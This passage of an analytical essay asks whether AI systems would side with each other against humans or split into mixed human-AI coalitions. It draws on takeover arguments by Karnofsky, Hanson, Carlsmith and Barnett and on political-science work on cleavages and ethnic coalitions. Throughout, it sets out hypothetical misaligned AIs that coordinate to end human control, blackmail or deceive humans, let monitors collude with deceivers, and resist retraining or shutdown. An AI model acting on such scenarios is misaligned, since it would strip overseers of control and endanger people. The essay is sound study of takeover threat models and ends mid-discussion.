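# Whether AI versus human would be the main dividing line in a world of many AIs

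## The claim that AIs would side with AIs, and the objection to it

Many accounts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) describe a conflict between AI systems and humanity. Critics object that AI systems have different makers, owners and goals, so a war in a world full of them might be between states, companies or groups of related systems, with humans and AIs together on each side. People who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about who would ally with whom.

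Suppose that two countries go to war over a shipping lane at a time when AI systems do most of the planning, programming and logistics in both. One navy uses systems from one company, the other navy uses systems from a rival, and banks in both countries use systems from a third. Each country's people and AIs may fight together against the other country's. Each side would then be a mixed coalition, an alliance that contains both humans and AI systems and opposes another such alliance. Or the AIs in both navies and all the banks may turn on both populations. That would be a human-AI divide, a line of conflict with humans on one side and AI systems on the other. Or the banks' systems may act together across the border while the navies' systems keep serving their own countries.

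"The AIs" can mean models, instances or model families. A model is a trained AI system, consisting of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context, meaning the text and data it works from. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the models, but other organisations often operate them. The banks in the example choose what their instances do but took no part in training the models. Models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestors form a model family, or lineage. The two navies may therefore run unrelated models, while banks on both sides of the border run instances of the same model.

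A model is misaligned when its goals conflict with those of the people it should serve. Here, a model has a goal if its behaviour reliably steers towards some outcome, whether or not the model is conscious. This definition of misalignment compares a model's goals only with people's, so two misaligned models may have goals that conflict with each other as badly as with human goals.

### Why AIs with different goals might still combine

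The claim that AIs would side with AIs does not require them to share goals or care about each other. Suppose one misaligned model seeks ever more computing power to prove theorems, and another seeks to raise its owner's share price, by fraud if need be. Humans can switch off or retrain both models, and humans hold the chips and electricity that both could use, so the end of human control would help each of them. They therefore have a shared structural interest, which is something that would benefit all members of a category because of their position, whether or not they know it. An alliance based on this interest could be brief and still last long enough to end human control. States have often united against a common enemy and then quarrelled over what they won.

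Some writers add that AIs would be unusually good at forming alliances. The post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that they could merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the simplest version, two systems with functions U₁ and U₂ would bargain over a weight w and build a successor that maximises wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂. Both have reason to accept if each expects a better outcome from the successor than from a fight. The merger would not need courts or armies to enforce it, as human treaties do, because neither system would still exist separately to break the agreement.

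*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a discussion, asks both why AIs should coordinate better than humans do among themselves and why they should coordinate better with each other than with humans. Adele Lopez answered that sufficiently intelligent systems would recognise that coordination gets them more of what they want, and would be clever enough to overcome the obstacles to it. This answer mostly concerns general skill at cooperation, which an AI could also use to strike bargains with a government or a company. A human-AI divide needs the further premise that AIs can make deals with each other that humans cannot join. Another answer was that if progress were very fast, the AIs in existence might all be the same system or close branches of it. This is a reason to expect shared goals, but only in a world where one lineage has left the others far behind.

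*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by Holden Karnofsky, a charity founder who later joined Anthropic, is one of the clearest statements of the two-sided picture. Karnofsky assumes that humans, for some reason, keep building AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity," and asks who would win. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ computing operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The hardware that trained it could then supply 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money to rent more machines. Karnofsky thinks that with such numbers, AIs could win even if they were no cleverer than people.

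Karnofsky also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so a balance of power would restrain everyone. He replies that if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. The reply is sound given that premise, but the premise rules out a balance of power among coalitions of humans and AIs. Karnofsky openly sets aside whether and why AIs would attack, and presents his argument as a conditional. It is evidence of what a united AI population could do, not that AIs would unite. Even the AIs in his scenario recruit human allies, through blackmail, deception and sincere promises of good treatment later.

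### Hanson's charge of "othering"

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that many people supply the missing premise out of prejudice. He describes "othering" as an attempt to present a united front in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), which he wrote against calls for a moratorium on AI research. He says people do it when they foresee a conflict or a chance to dominate, and expect to do better by refusing to trade and negotiate with outsiders the way they do with each other.

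Hanson developed this diagnosis after recording conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people of very different opinions. He had been struck by how little discussion narrowed the disagreement. In one exercise, the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in prediction) gave 0.38%. Hanson's *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* concludes that the factor that best explains the spread of opinion is how partial people feel towards their own end of an "us-them" axis running from humans to AI. People who favour their own race, gender or nation tend to think worse of outsiders and to believe that outsiders share some essence. In the same way, Hanson argues, people partial to humans expect AIs to vary less, lie more, be more selfish, and be more willing and able to organise a violent revolution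 together. If he is right, the picture of AI conflict as humans against AIs partly reflects the observer's own partiality to humans.

Hanson's *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* explains the bias as a product of evolution. Humans distrust creatures that differ more from them, and ally against them with creatures that differ less. This habit often made sense because groups of similar creatures were often breeding groups, in which natural selection favoured members who helped one another. Hanson thinks the habit is mistaken when applied to AIs, which he regards as descendants who will inherit human humour, markets and law. A reader replied that evolution also gave humans instincts against predators, parasites and hostile tribes, and that advanced AIs could well be more like these than like great-grandchildren.

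Hanson's main evidence for the bias is that people who think AI values will be alien also tend to think that AIs will change faster, deserve less moral weight and coordinate better. He says these correlations would be puzzling without partiality as a common cause. But someone who has concluded, for technical reasons, that training produces strange goals will naturally rate AIs as more different and more dangerous, which could explain the correlations without partiality. Hanson himself allows that seeing differences can lead to othering as well as the reverse, and his sample consisted of people he had invited to talk. A belief can also be true even if people reached it through bias. Hanson's diagnosis is a good reason to ask for an argument when someone assumes that AIs would act as one, but it cannot settle what they would do.

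Hanson's positive case is economic. He expects many organisations to supply many competing AIs, with law and customers pressing them to make their AIs behave. He divides the world into the AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everybody else. If all three groups save at similar rates and suffer similar rates of theft, the AIs and the owners will grow richer relative to the third group, which today includes almost everyone. Hanson is not describing how a war would divide people, but a conflict over that wealth would put human owners on the same side as the AIs.

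Hanson does not rule out a "grabby" violent revolution, in which "a coalition of many AIs and their allies" seizes assets and most humans die. But any coalition that temporarily held most of the force could attempt this. Working adults, for example, could kill the retired and take their savings. Hanson thinks law, social disapproval and fear prevent this more than kindness does. The plotters would fear that a first seizure would make later ones easier, and that they could be the victims. The same fear could hold back AIs, since any of them could be the next target after a successful grab. It would protect humans less if the plotters could count on one another afterwards, for instance because they had merged.

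### Carlsmith's reconstruction

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's critique as an argument. It says that worried people fear future AIs far more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values whose pursuit leaves the future almost worthless. According to the argument, neither belief is true, so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group. Hanson had already complained in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that people presume even badly aligned humans would share far more of their values than AIs would, and can't explain much about why.

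Hanson's objection rests on two claims, that AIs will be more like present humans than the worriers expect and that future humans will be less like present humans. Carlsmith thinks Hanson argues too little for the first claim. Developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy, but Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from this to the conclusion that AI values will resemble human ones. An employee can fit a job perfectly without sharing the owner's aims. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that the law will keep protecting people. Legal and social incentives protect people from murder and dispossession today, but they may stop constraining AIs once AIs hold most of the hard power.

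Carlsmith is more interested in the other half. Human values have changed enormously, and Hanson denies that reasoning drove much of the change, so our distant descendants might have values that appal us even without AI. This possibility does little to show that AIs are safe. Carlsmith replies that if Hanson is right and we care how the future goes, the natural inference is that humans should steer their descendants' values more, though he admits that this makes him uneasy.

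He also denies that fear of AI is generally prejudice. If Bob enjoys murder and is gaining power, fear of Bob is reasonable and based on a real difference. Many of the people most worried about AI care about the welfare of digital minds and don't think it matters that those minds run on silicon.

### Why clever people do not form a party

Carlsmith's reconstruction covers what AIs would value and do, but leaves out Hanson's remark about variety and coordination. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, added this point in a comment under Carlsmith's essay on 10 January 2024. He wrote that Hanson is also rejecting out-group homogeneity, the habit of seeing another group's members as more alike than they are. Barnett compared AIs with smart people, who could in principle band together and defeat everyone else. They don't, because few of them see "smart people" as an identity, and their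 interests are so varied that they would gain little by uniting. That is, they lack group consciousness, which is members' awareness of belonging to one category and readiness to act for it. Barnett expects future conflicts over power to have both AIs and humans on each side.

The comparison with clever people shows that superior ability and a common label are not enough to produce an alliance, but it is a weaker guide to what AIs would do. Intelligence comes in degrees, so no clear line separates clever people from everyone else, while the line between a human and a present-day AI is easy to draw. Clever people also have parents, spouses and children outside the group. And nobody proposes to retrain or delete clever people as a class, whereas every AI in commercial use is subject to both. AIs may therefore have a shared structural interest that clever people lack, though it has not been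 shown that such an interest would lead to group consciousness.

One of three consequences Barnett drew for stories of AI takeover is that many AIs, even many copies of one model, should not count as a single agent. He cites a story by Cotra in which "Alex" sometimes refers to one copy of a model and sometimes to the whole coalition of copies. How serious this mistake is depends on the kind of goal the copies have. If they all aim for the same state of the world, such as one with as many theorems as possible, it matters little to any copy which of them brings it about, and "Alex" is a tolerable shorthand. If each aims for success at its own task or for its own reward, identical copies can be rivals, just as identical twins can compete for an inheritance.

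Conspiracy is also dangerous for the conspirators, because organising a violent plan requires telling others about it, and each person told may disagree and expose it. AIs approaching other AIs would run the same risk. If every recruit has an independent 1% chance of giving the plan away, a plot with 100 recruits stays secret about 37% of the time, and a plot with 500 less than 1% of the time. Copies of one model would not be independent in this way, because they tend to respond alike when approached in the same way in similar contexts. A plotter that is itself a copy might predict their answer from its own. Barnett's point is therefore strongest for plots that cross model families, which are the plots that a general human-AI divide would require.

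Barnett's remaining consequence concerns AIs trained to catch deception by other AIs. In takeover stories, the monitor often joins the deceiver. Barnett sees no strong reason to assume this, because the monitor need not regard itself as "an AI" in a struggle against "the humans". A reader who signed as Nick K. objected the next day that Barnett was assuming many robustly aligned AIs. The objection has some force, since a monitor that carries on with its assigned work is one whose training succeeded. But a misaligned monitor might also expose a rival if that served its own goals better than staying silent. Barnett's argument requires only that the monitor not act out of solidarity with other AIs.

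### Three questions under one dispute

Much of this argument treats questions that can have different answers as if they were one. Whether "AI" is a meaningful category depends on what the systems have in common in how developers make them, what they rely on, and how they differ from people. Hanson's complaint about essentialism addresses this question. But showing that the category is meaningful does little to show that it would lead to war. Left-handed people, for example, are a real category with a few common interests, and no country has fought a civil war over handedness.

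The salience of the distinction between AIs and humans is how far it determines whom people or AI systems side with, not just how visible it is. Karnofsky assumes high salience, while Barnett argues by analogy for low salience. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on every technical fact about how AIs resemble one another. Salience may also differ between the two groups. Humans could unite against AIs, as one would expect from Hanson's account of inherited distrust, while the AIs remained divided among themselves.

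Humans could be harmed or lose influence even if AIs never united. Nick K. granted Barnett that a natural, unified coalition of AIs was not inevitable, but added that the other outcomes might "look functionally the same for us." For example, a conflict between AIs could harm humans even if neither side intended to. Carlsmith's doubt about law also applies, because courts could lose their hold on powerful AIs that were all pursuing separate ends. Even Hanson, the most relaxed of these writers, allows in his Quillette essay that AIs which save more, produce more, or manage affairs their owners can't follow might gradually grow richer relative to humans. Humans could then live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilisation, without any AIs having conspired.

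## How one division in a society comes to outweigh the others

Political scientists call a lasting division along which people in a society take sides, such as class, religion or region, a cleavage. Two cleavages are cross-cutting if they split the population differently, so that opponents on one are often allies on the other, and reinforcing if they split it the same way. In Austria between the world wars, most union members backed a Socialist party that opposed the power of the Church, while many farmers and employers backed a Catholic party. Class and religion reinforced each other, and in February 1934 the two camps fought a short civil war. In Italy, class and religion were cross-cutting, since Liberals and Socialists opposed each other over wages but both distrusted priests. Mussolini still ended Italian democracy in the 1920s, so cross-cutting cleavages at most restrain conflict.

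The division between humans and AIs would be the main one only if it outweighed divisions by nationality, employer and model family. Nationality cuts across it, since two warring navies would both contain humans and AIs. Legal status reinforces it, since humans today can vote, own property and go to court, and the law protects them from being killed, while AIs have none of these rights and no legal protection from deletion.

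### How cross-cutting may soften conflict

The German sociologist Georg Simmel observed in 1908 that a modern person belongs to several overlapping social circles, such as a family, a trade, a church and a regiment. Building on Simmel, Lewis Coser argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that a society with many quarrels along different lines is less likely to split in two along any one of them, because each quarrel sets people against some of their allies in the others. Seymour Martin Lipset argued in *Political Man* (1960) that such crossing ties are one of the things that help a democracy last.

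Divided loyalty can keep one division from outweighing the others. A Protestant worker whose union is half Catholic would lose friends, strike funds and perhaps a job if Protestants attacked Catholics, so he wants the religious dispute to stay small. Alliances also shift from one issue to the next. If Catholics and Protestants will need each other's votes on wages next year, both have reason not to ruin each other this year, and a group that loses today can expect to win later. Finally, people with ties to the other side restrain their own by refusing to join an attack, arguing against it, or warning its targets.

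All of this assumes that members have something to lose on more than one side. An AI that plans convoys may work with human officers every day, but its loyalty is divided only if it wants something it would lose by turning on them. Restraint is easier to imagine than divided loyalty, since a monitor like the one Barnett describes could expose a plot without being loyal to humans.

In 1967, Lipset and the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan asked which differences become cleavages. They traced European party systems to four old disputes: between centre and periphery, Church and state, countryside and industry, and owners and workers. The disputes lasted because parties, unions and churches recruited from one side or the other, and the parties of the 1960s were still largely those of the 1920s. If Lipset and Rokkan are right, a difference matters in politics once organisations form around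 it. States and companies already organise humans and AIs together, while AIs have no party or union of their own.

### An index of cross-cutting

Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor measure how far two cleavages cut across each other in *The Analysis of Political Cleavages* (1970). Their index is the share of all pairs of people who are in the same group on one cleavage but in different groups on the other. For example, 50 humans and 50 AIs make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If two rival blocs, North and South, each have 25 of the humans and 25 of the AIs, then 1,250 pairs are of the same kind but in different blocs (625 pairs of humans and 625 pairs of AIs). Another 1,250 pairs are in the same bloc but of different kinds. The index is 2,500 / 4,950, or 0.51.

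If North has 40 humans and 10 AIs, and South has 10 humans and 40 AIs, only 1,600 pairs are on the same side of one cleavage and on opposite sides of the other, and the index falls to 0.32. If all the humans are in North and all the AIs are in South, there are no such pairs and the index is 0.

The calculation gives every member equal weight, which is unrealistic if AIs do most of the work and hold most of the weapons. Suppose instead that we weight members by power, that humans hold 10% of it, and that each bloc has half of the human power and half of the AI power. Two units of power drawn at random are both human or both AI with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and half of those pairs are in different blocs, which gives 0.41. One is human and the other AI with probability 0.18, and half of those pairs are in the same bloc, which gives 0.09. The index is the sum, 0.50, almost the same as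 before. It would still be 0.50 if humans held 1% of the power, or none. The index can therefore be high even when humans have no leverage over either bloc.

Another flaw of the index is that it falls when groups are unequal in size. Suppose that AIs are 90% of a large population, and that North contains 90% of the humans and 90% of the AIs. Knowing that someone is human would not help you guess their bloc, yet the index is only 0.30, lower than in the 40/10 case. *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (Selway 2011) proposed a measure that avoids this. It depends on how similarly the groups on one cleavage spread across the groups on another, so this society would count as fully cross-cutting. Selway's data set covers 128 countries, and South Africa is its example of a low value for race and income, because white South Africans have much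 higher average incomes than black South Africans.

Neither measure accounts for what people care about. Birth month cuts across religion, class and region almost perfectly, but it doesn't moderate conflict because people don't take sides based on it.

### Tests in Africa and across countries

In *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Posner studied salience while holding culture nearly constant. In 1891 the British South Africa Company drew what is now the border between Malawi and Zambia for administrative convenience, and it runs through the lands of two peoples, the Chewas and the Tumbukas. Posner compared Chewa and Tumbuka villages on one side with nearby ones on the other. In the Malawian villages, more than half of the people he surveyed would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other group, and more than half would not marry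 into it. In the Zambian villages, fewer than a quarter gave either answer.

Posner attributes the difference to the size of each group relative to the country. Chewas were about 28% of Malawi's population and Tumbukas about 12%, so each group was large enough for a politician to build a following on, and they competed. In Zambia they were about 7% and 4%. Neither could win much alone, so politicians appealed to both as Easterners, against larger blocs from the rest of the country. The study covers only one border and a handful of villages, so it is hard to rule out other differences between the countries. Malawi's first president, Hastings Banda, promoted Chewa language and culture for three decades, which alone could have caused resentment. But he would have had less reason to do so if Chewas had been 7% of the population, as in Zambia.

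Two model families could be in the same position as the Chewas and Tumbukas. Each might be a serious contender in one country, where it runs half the economy, but a minor one worldwide. They would then have reason to compete within that country and ally outside it, even though the differences between them would be the same in both settings.

Mali has many ethnic groups, but ethnicity poorly predicts how Malians vote, and parties do not form along ethnic lines. Dunning and Harrison (2010), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, trace this partly to joking kinship, or cousinage. People with traditionally paired surnames, such as Traoré and Diarra, treat one another as cousins, trade ritual insults such as "you eat beans", and are supposed to help each other. Many of these ties connect people from different ethnic groups. Dunning and Harrison showed more than 800 people in Bamako, the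 capital, a recorded speech by a supposed candidate for the National Assembly, and randomly varied what they told viewers about his surname. The surname revealed both his ethnic group and whether he was the viewer's joking cousin. Viewers rated a cousin from another ethnic group about as highly as a member of their own group who was not a cousin.

The surname each viewer heard was chosen at random, so it must have caused the difference in ratings. This is good evidence that a cross-cutting tie can offset an ethnic one in a person's judgment of a politician. It is weaker evidence about violence, because viewers risked nothing by rating a stranger on a screen and the experiment did not vary whether Mali had cousinage.

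Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, studied civil war with data from more than 100 countries. They reasoned that a rebel leader has trouble raising an army in a society where class, region and religion cut strongly across ethnicity, because fewer potential fighters identify with the ethnic cause, the leader has less social control over them, and members of the ethnic group talk to each other less. In their data, civil wars were on average nearly twelve times less likely to begin in such societies.

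These correlations cannot show that cross-cutting keeps the peace. Peace also produces cross-cutting, because people who feel safe move to each other's districts, intermarry and work in each other's firms, while war drives them back to their own groups. A capable state or a growing economy could produce both the mixing and the peace. Caselli and Coleman (2013), in *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict*, raise a related problem with predicting conflict from the sizes of ethnic groups. People change their ethnic identity in response to conflict, so group sizes may be an effect of conflict rather than a cause. New civil wars are also rare, so even a ratio as large as twelve can depend on a few cases.

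Other research suggests that the importance of a division depends largely on which other divisions coincide with it. *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict* (Wimmer, Cederman and Min) found that very diverse countries were no more prone to armed conflict than others, and that the distribution of state power among ethnic groups mattered more. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) found that ethnic groups much richer or much poorer than their country's average fought more often than groups near the average. *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict* (Robertson and Pop-Eleches, 2011) concluded from survey experiments in Kyrgyzstan that cross-cutting divisions alone are not enough to produce cooperation. Shared workplaces might therefore do little to prevent a human-AI divide if wealth and political power split exactly along the same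 line.

### Why coalitions form on marks that outsiders cannot fake

A theory about dividing spoils gives the best reason to expect a human-AI divide. In *Why Ethnic Politics and "Pork" Tend to Go Together*, Fearon (1999) asks why so many political coalitions are ethnic when people could as easily combine by class, occupation or opinion. By "pork" he means goods that everybody wants more of and that one person can have only if another goes without, such as government jobs and contracts. Members of a coalition that wins pork want it to be no larger than necessary, since every extra member reduces their shares, so they need a way to keep losers from joining. Party membership doesn't keep losers out, because anyone can join a party. Ethnicity works better because it depends on who a person's parents were.

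Fearon illustrates this with a game. Every citizen votes for a social category, which may be as narrow as used-car dealers or as broad as human beings. The category with the most votes wins $10 million, and its members split the money equally, whether or not they voted for it. The best category to belong to is therefore the smallest one that can win.

If the winning category has 1,000 members, each receives $10,000. But if outsiders can join at a cost of $4,000, they will keep joining until there are 2,500 members and each share is worth only $4,000. The higher the cost of joining, the smaller the winning group can stay and the more each member can receive.

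When a trait no longer keeps others out of a dominant group, the group may define itself by a different one. Fearon cites the political scientist Donald Horowitz's example of English colonists in seventeenth-century North America, who first called themselves Christians and their African slaves heathens. Some slaves then became Christians, and from about 1680 the colonists spoke of whites and blacks instead. Slaves could not become white by converting, so the new division removed baptism as a possible way out of slavery.

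Fearon acknowledges that his evidence is weak, presenting it as conventional wisdom that may not survive closer study. In data from 81 countries, those with more ethnic groups tended to have higher government spending, as he would predict if spending measures available pork. The relationship was no longer statistically significant after he controlled for national income.

The economists Caselli and Coleman turned the argument into a model of conflict. A stronger group A decides whether to seize a country's common resources, such as land, minerals or control of the state, from a weaker group B. Let n be A's share of the population, z the income from common resources per head of the whole population, and y the income per head that nobody can seize. In peace, everyone receives y + z. If A attacks, a fraction δ of all income is lost, and some members of B pass as members of A, which raises A's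 share from n to n′. Each member of A then receives (1 − δ)(y + z/n′). A attacks only if this is more than y + z.

Suppose the groups are equal in size, y is 1, z is 0.5, and conflict destroys 10% of income. Peace gives each member of A 1.5. If nobody in B can pass as a member of A, an attack gives each member of A 0.9 × (1 + 0.5/0.5) = 1.8, so A attacks. If passing costs 60% of a person's income, members of B pass until a share of the spoils is worth only 0.6, by which time A has grown to 83% of the population. An attack then gives 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, so A prefers peace, and the ability to pass has protected B. If passing costs 80%, A grows only to 62.5% and an attack gives 1.62, so A still attacks.

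This protection becomes stronger as the prize grows. If z rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while passing still costs 80%, everybody in B passes, and A gains nothing by attacking. In Caselli and Coleman's model, conflict is therefore most likely when the prize is medium-sized. But if passing is impossible, a larger prize always makes an attack more tempting. AI could greatly increase the wealth that one side might seize, so if nobody can pass between humans and AIs, this theory predicts a greater risk of conflict.

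People make more mistakes in identifying a stranger's ethnic group than they would in telling a human in the room from a rack of computer chips. Caselli and Coleman describe an experiment in Uganda in which people guessed the ethnic group of strangers from digital images. Members of the largest group, the Baganda, recognised other Baganda about 70% of the time and mistook people from other groups for Baganda about 20% of the time. Some participants could fool members of other groups when the researchers gave them a reason to try.

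### Whether outsiders could pass as AIs

Humans and AIs are harder to tell apart over text or telephone than in person. An AI can write and speak well enough to pass for a human. A human can claim to be an AI, but could not give a thousand correct answers in a second if asked to. In a conflict over land, power stations or compute (the chips, power and data-center capacity used to train and run AI systems), humans could insist on meeting claimants in person, and AIs could accept only messages with a cryptographic signature from a particular chip. Being an AI is therefore about as hard to fake as a mark of group membership can be.

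Humans and AIs could still get around the difficulty of passing as each other by using proxies. A person who controls an obedient AI does not need to pretend to be one, because the AI can pass any test of being an AI, collect a share of the spoils and hand it over. An AI could likewise pay or blackmail a human to hold land for it. Passing from one ethnic group to another often meant cutting off one's family for good, while using a proxy can take no more than an instruction. A coalition of AIs that wanted to exclude humans would therefore also have to exclude every AI that served humans, even though no visible mark identifies those AIs. An AI loyal to its owner could join the coalition, pretend to agree with its plans and report them to the owner.

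Fearon's discussion of men and women raises another difficulty. Sex is conspicuous, few people can change it, and it divides the population nearly in half, so his theory would seem to favour a party of women. Many students do write down their sex when he asks them to play the game. Fearon explains the lack of such parties by arguing that men and women live in households and share income, so a coalition that split families would offset its members' gains with losses to their own households.

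Companies that combine human owners with AI workers are a little like such households, but the comparison fits the owners better than the AIs. An owner whose income depends on AIs would lose by joining a war against AIs in general. An AI usually has no claim on its company's profits, so it would lose nothing comparable by turning on the owner, unless its goals included the company's success.

Caselli and Coleman contrast their theory with one by the political scientist Kanchan Chandra, in which voters use ethnicity as an easily observed clue to whom a politician will favour. Being an AI would be a poor clue of that sort if models have unrelated goals, because one AI could then infer very little about what another would do with power from the fact that it is an AI.

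### Why the winners might exclude other AIs

Wanting a small coalition would also give AIs a reason to shut out other AIs. Suppose humans hold 10% of all power, three model families hold 30% each, and any coalition with more than half can take everything. A coalition of all the AIs would hold 90%, but any two families could win with 60%, and each would get half of the spoils instead of a third. If there were only two families, with 45% each, the smallest winning coalition would be one family and the humans, with 55%, so greed alone would produce a coalition of AIs and humans.

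An alliance of all AIs is the smallest winning alliance only in special cases, such as when humans hold 45% of power and two AI families share the other 55%. By Fearon's logic, the danger of a human-AI divide is therefore greatest at about the time when AIs together come to hold slightly more than half of all power. Before then, AIs cannot win without humans, and well after it, they no longer all need each other. *Ethnicity or class?* (Huber 2014) uses a similar idea in a theory of elections. When there are very many poor voters, a party of the poor would have to share its winnings among too many people, so poor voters may turn to smaller ethnic parties.

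Unlike a party in an election, an attacker in a war may want far more than half of the power to be sure of winning. Fearon also argues that people form broad coalitions when the issue is a policy rather than how to divide goods. One example is the choice of official language in a country with two large language groups. If nearly all members of one group want one policy and nearly all of the other want the opposite, sides can form along group lines without any wish to exclude allies, because a victory for a language benefits all its speakers equally. Whether humans may switch off or retrain AIs could be an issue of this kind. One AI's freedom from retraining does not reduce another's, so an alliance to secure it would have less reason to stay small.

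The shared interest in escaping human control is for this reason a better foundation for a human-AI divide than the spoils. But a government or company could offer a particular model protection from retraining in return for its help against the others, so that model could gain individually what the AIs had a shared interest in seeking together. Even if AIs did unite against humans, they might not stay united for long. Fearon notes that when a Telugu-speaking state separated from the Indian state of Madras in 1953, divisions of caste, region and religion among Telugu speakers soon became the basis of politics there. AIs that had escaped human control could likewise split by model family.

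In his game, a category can also win without being anyone's best choice. If everybody expects everybody else to vote for a category, its members do best by voting for it too. In principle, political science professors could win the $10 million if the rest of the country failed to agree on an alternative. For models trained on decades of stories about robot uprisings, "AIs against humans" might be an obvious plan to coordinate on, even if other alliances would benefit them more.

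### When the model fits AIs

Caselli and Coleman's model applies to AIs only if individual AIs want more of what the winners divide and expect to receive a share. An AI that cares only about finishing its assigned task might stop wanting compute once the task is done. The members of each group must also agree, because Caselli and Coleman do not model how a group decides on war. They assume that its members are identical, so what is good for one is good for all. That assumption fits copies that share a goal better than a mixture of AIs with conflicting goals.

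How much a conflict destroys matters as much as the mark that tells the groups apart. If conflict in the numerical example destroyed 25% of all income instead of 10%, the attackers would gain nothing even if nobody in the weaker group could pass as one of them, since 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. AIs that depend on power stations and chip factories run by humans would also lose a lot in a conflict with humans, but they would lose less as machines took over the work.

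The model also assumes that both groups share the common resources equally in peace, which gives AIs a larger share than they have now. If AIs were the stronger group and received none of these resources, their peacetime income would be 1 instead of 1.5, and they would gain from attacking as long as the attack destroyed less than half of all income. This supports giving AIs some stake in peace, provided that the promise is credible. Caselli and Coleman rule out such bargains because they doubt that either side could bind itself to keep them. AIs that could inspect each other's code might make such promises to one another more easily than to humans.

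The hardest assumption to carry over to AIs is that a group has a definite number of members. An AI lineage can add members in seconds by copying itself, while an ethnic group takes generations to grow. In the earlier example of two blocs with 25 humans and 25 AIs each, if North runs ten copies of each of its AIs, it has 250 AIs, and the Rae-Taylor index falls from 0.51 to 0.26 although nobody has changed sides. If the copies all run more slowly on the same chips, nobody has gained any power either.

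Copying would also bring back the problem the mark was supposed to solve. Suppose that two lineages with 100 copies each defeat humanity and agree to divide the spoils equally among all AIs. One of them then makes 200 more copies and is entitled to three quarters of the spoils. A test of who is an AI can't prevent this, because every copy would pass. The winners would have to fix shares by lineage, or register copies and punish unauthorised ones, so each lineage would have to trust its recent ally about its numbers. Weighing groups by the compute they control instead of by their number of copies would avoid miscounting, but compute can change hands within hours, so a coalition that is just large enough to win may quickly become too small.

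## How people treat AIs as a separate group

Humans could treat AIs as a separate group even if AIs never sided with each other. The players in Fearon's game work out which category would benefit them most, but people also sort others without calculating this. They may group AIs together simply because AIs seem like a different kind of thing.

### When people think of themselves as humans

Self-categorization theory, which the psychologist John Turner and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, is meant to predict how people will categorize themselves. The same woman may think of herself as an individual, a nurse, a Canadian or a human being, depending on whom she is comparing herself with. When she thinks of herself mainly as a member of a group, she sees herself as interchangeable with its other members and follows the norms she associates with it. The broadest category in Turner's usual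 examples is "we humans", which people use when they compare themselves with animals or other nonhumans. They may now make the same comparison with AIs.

According to self-categorization theory, people see individuals as a group when the differences among them are small compared with their differences from everyone else in view. The meta-contrast ratio measures this by dividing the average difference between members and outsiders by the average difference among members. The higher the ratio, the better the category fits what people see.

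An observer might compare one human and one AI from each of two rival blocs, North and South. Suppose the observer sees a difference of 6 between any human and any AI and a difference of 3 between any member of North and any member of South, and adds the two where both apply. The two humans then differ by 3. Each human differs by 6 from the AI in the same bloc and by 9 from the AI in the other, for an average of 7.5. The ratio of the average difference from outsiders to the difference within the category is 7.5 / 3 = 2.5 for "humans". For "North" it is only 1, because its human and its AI differ by 6 from each other and by an average of 6 from the members of South.

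Now suppose war breaks out between the blocs, and the observer sees a difference of 12 between them instead of 3. The ratio for "humans" falls to 12 / 12 = 1, and the ratio for "North" rises to 15 / 6 = 2.5. Humans and AIs differ as much as before, but the observer now has more reason to sort by bloc.

A category must come readily to mind as well as fit well. People more readily use categories they have often used before, or that suit their present goals and fears. Someone raised on films about robot uprisings already has the category "the machines" before meeting one. Turner and his colleagues also thought that the members of a group must behave as the observer expects of such a group. An AI that helps defend a town against other AIs is a poor match for what those films lead people to expect.

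In this theory, a category is salient whenever someone uses it to make sense of the people around them. A category can be salient without deciding whom they side with. For example, a clerk may keep in mind all day that a colleague is an AI, because it affects how to phrase a request, without feeling loyal to humans in general.

### Teams and race

Race is highly visible, and for decades psychologists could find no situation in which people failed to notice it. In *Can race be erased?*, Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) argued that people notice race because in a segregated society it is a clue to who is allied with whom. Our ancestors travelled on foot and would almost never have met anyone from a distant population, so evolution is unlikely to have equipped them to sort people by race. But they needed to keep track of shifting coalitions, and could do so by any visible sign that happened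 to correlate with membership.

Kurzban and colleagues showed participants photographs of eight young men, with sentences from a quarrel between two teams. Each team had two black and two white members. Participants then took a surprise test of who had said what. People tend to confuse speakers they have put in the same category, so the mistakes revealed how participants had sorted the men. When all the men wore identical shirts, participants sorted them more strongly by race (effect size 0.67) than by team (0.31). When each team had its own shirt colour, less than four minutes of exposure was enough to raise the effect of team to 0.79 and lower the effect of race to 0.49.

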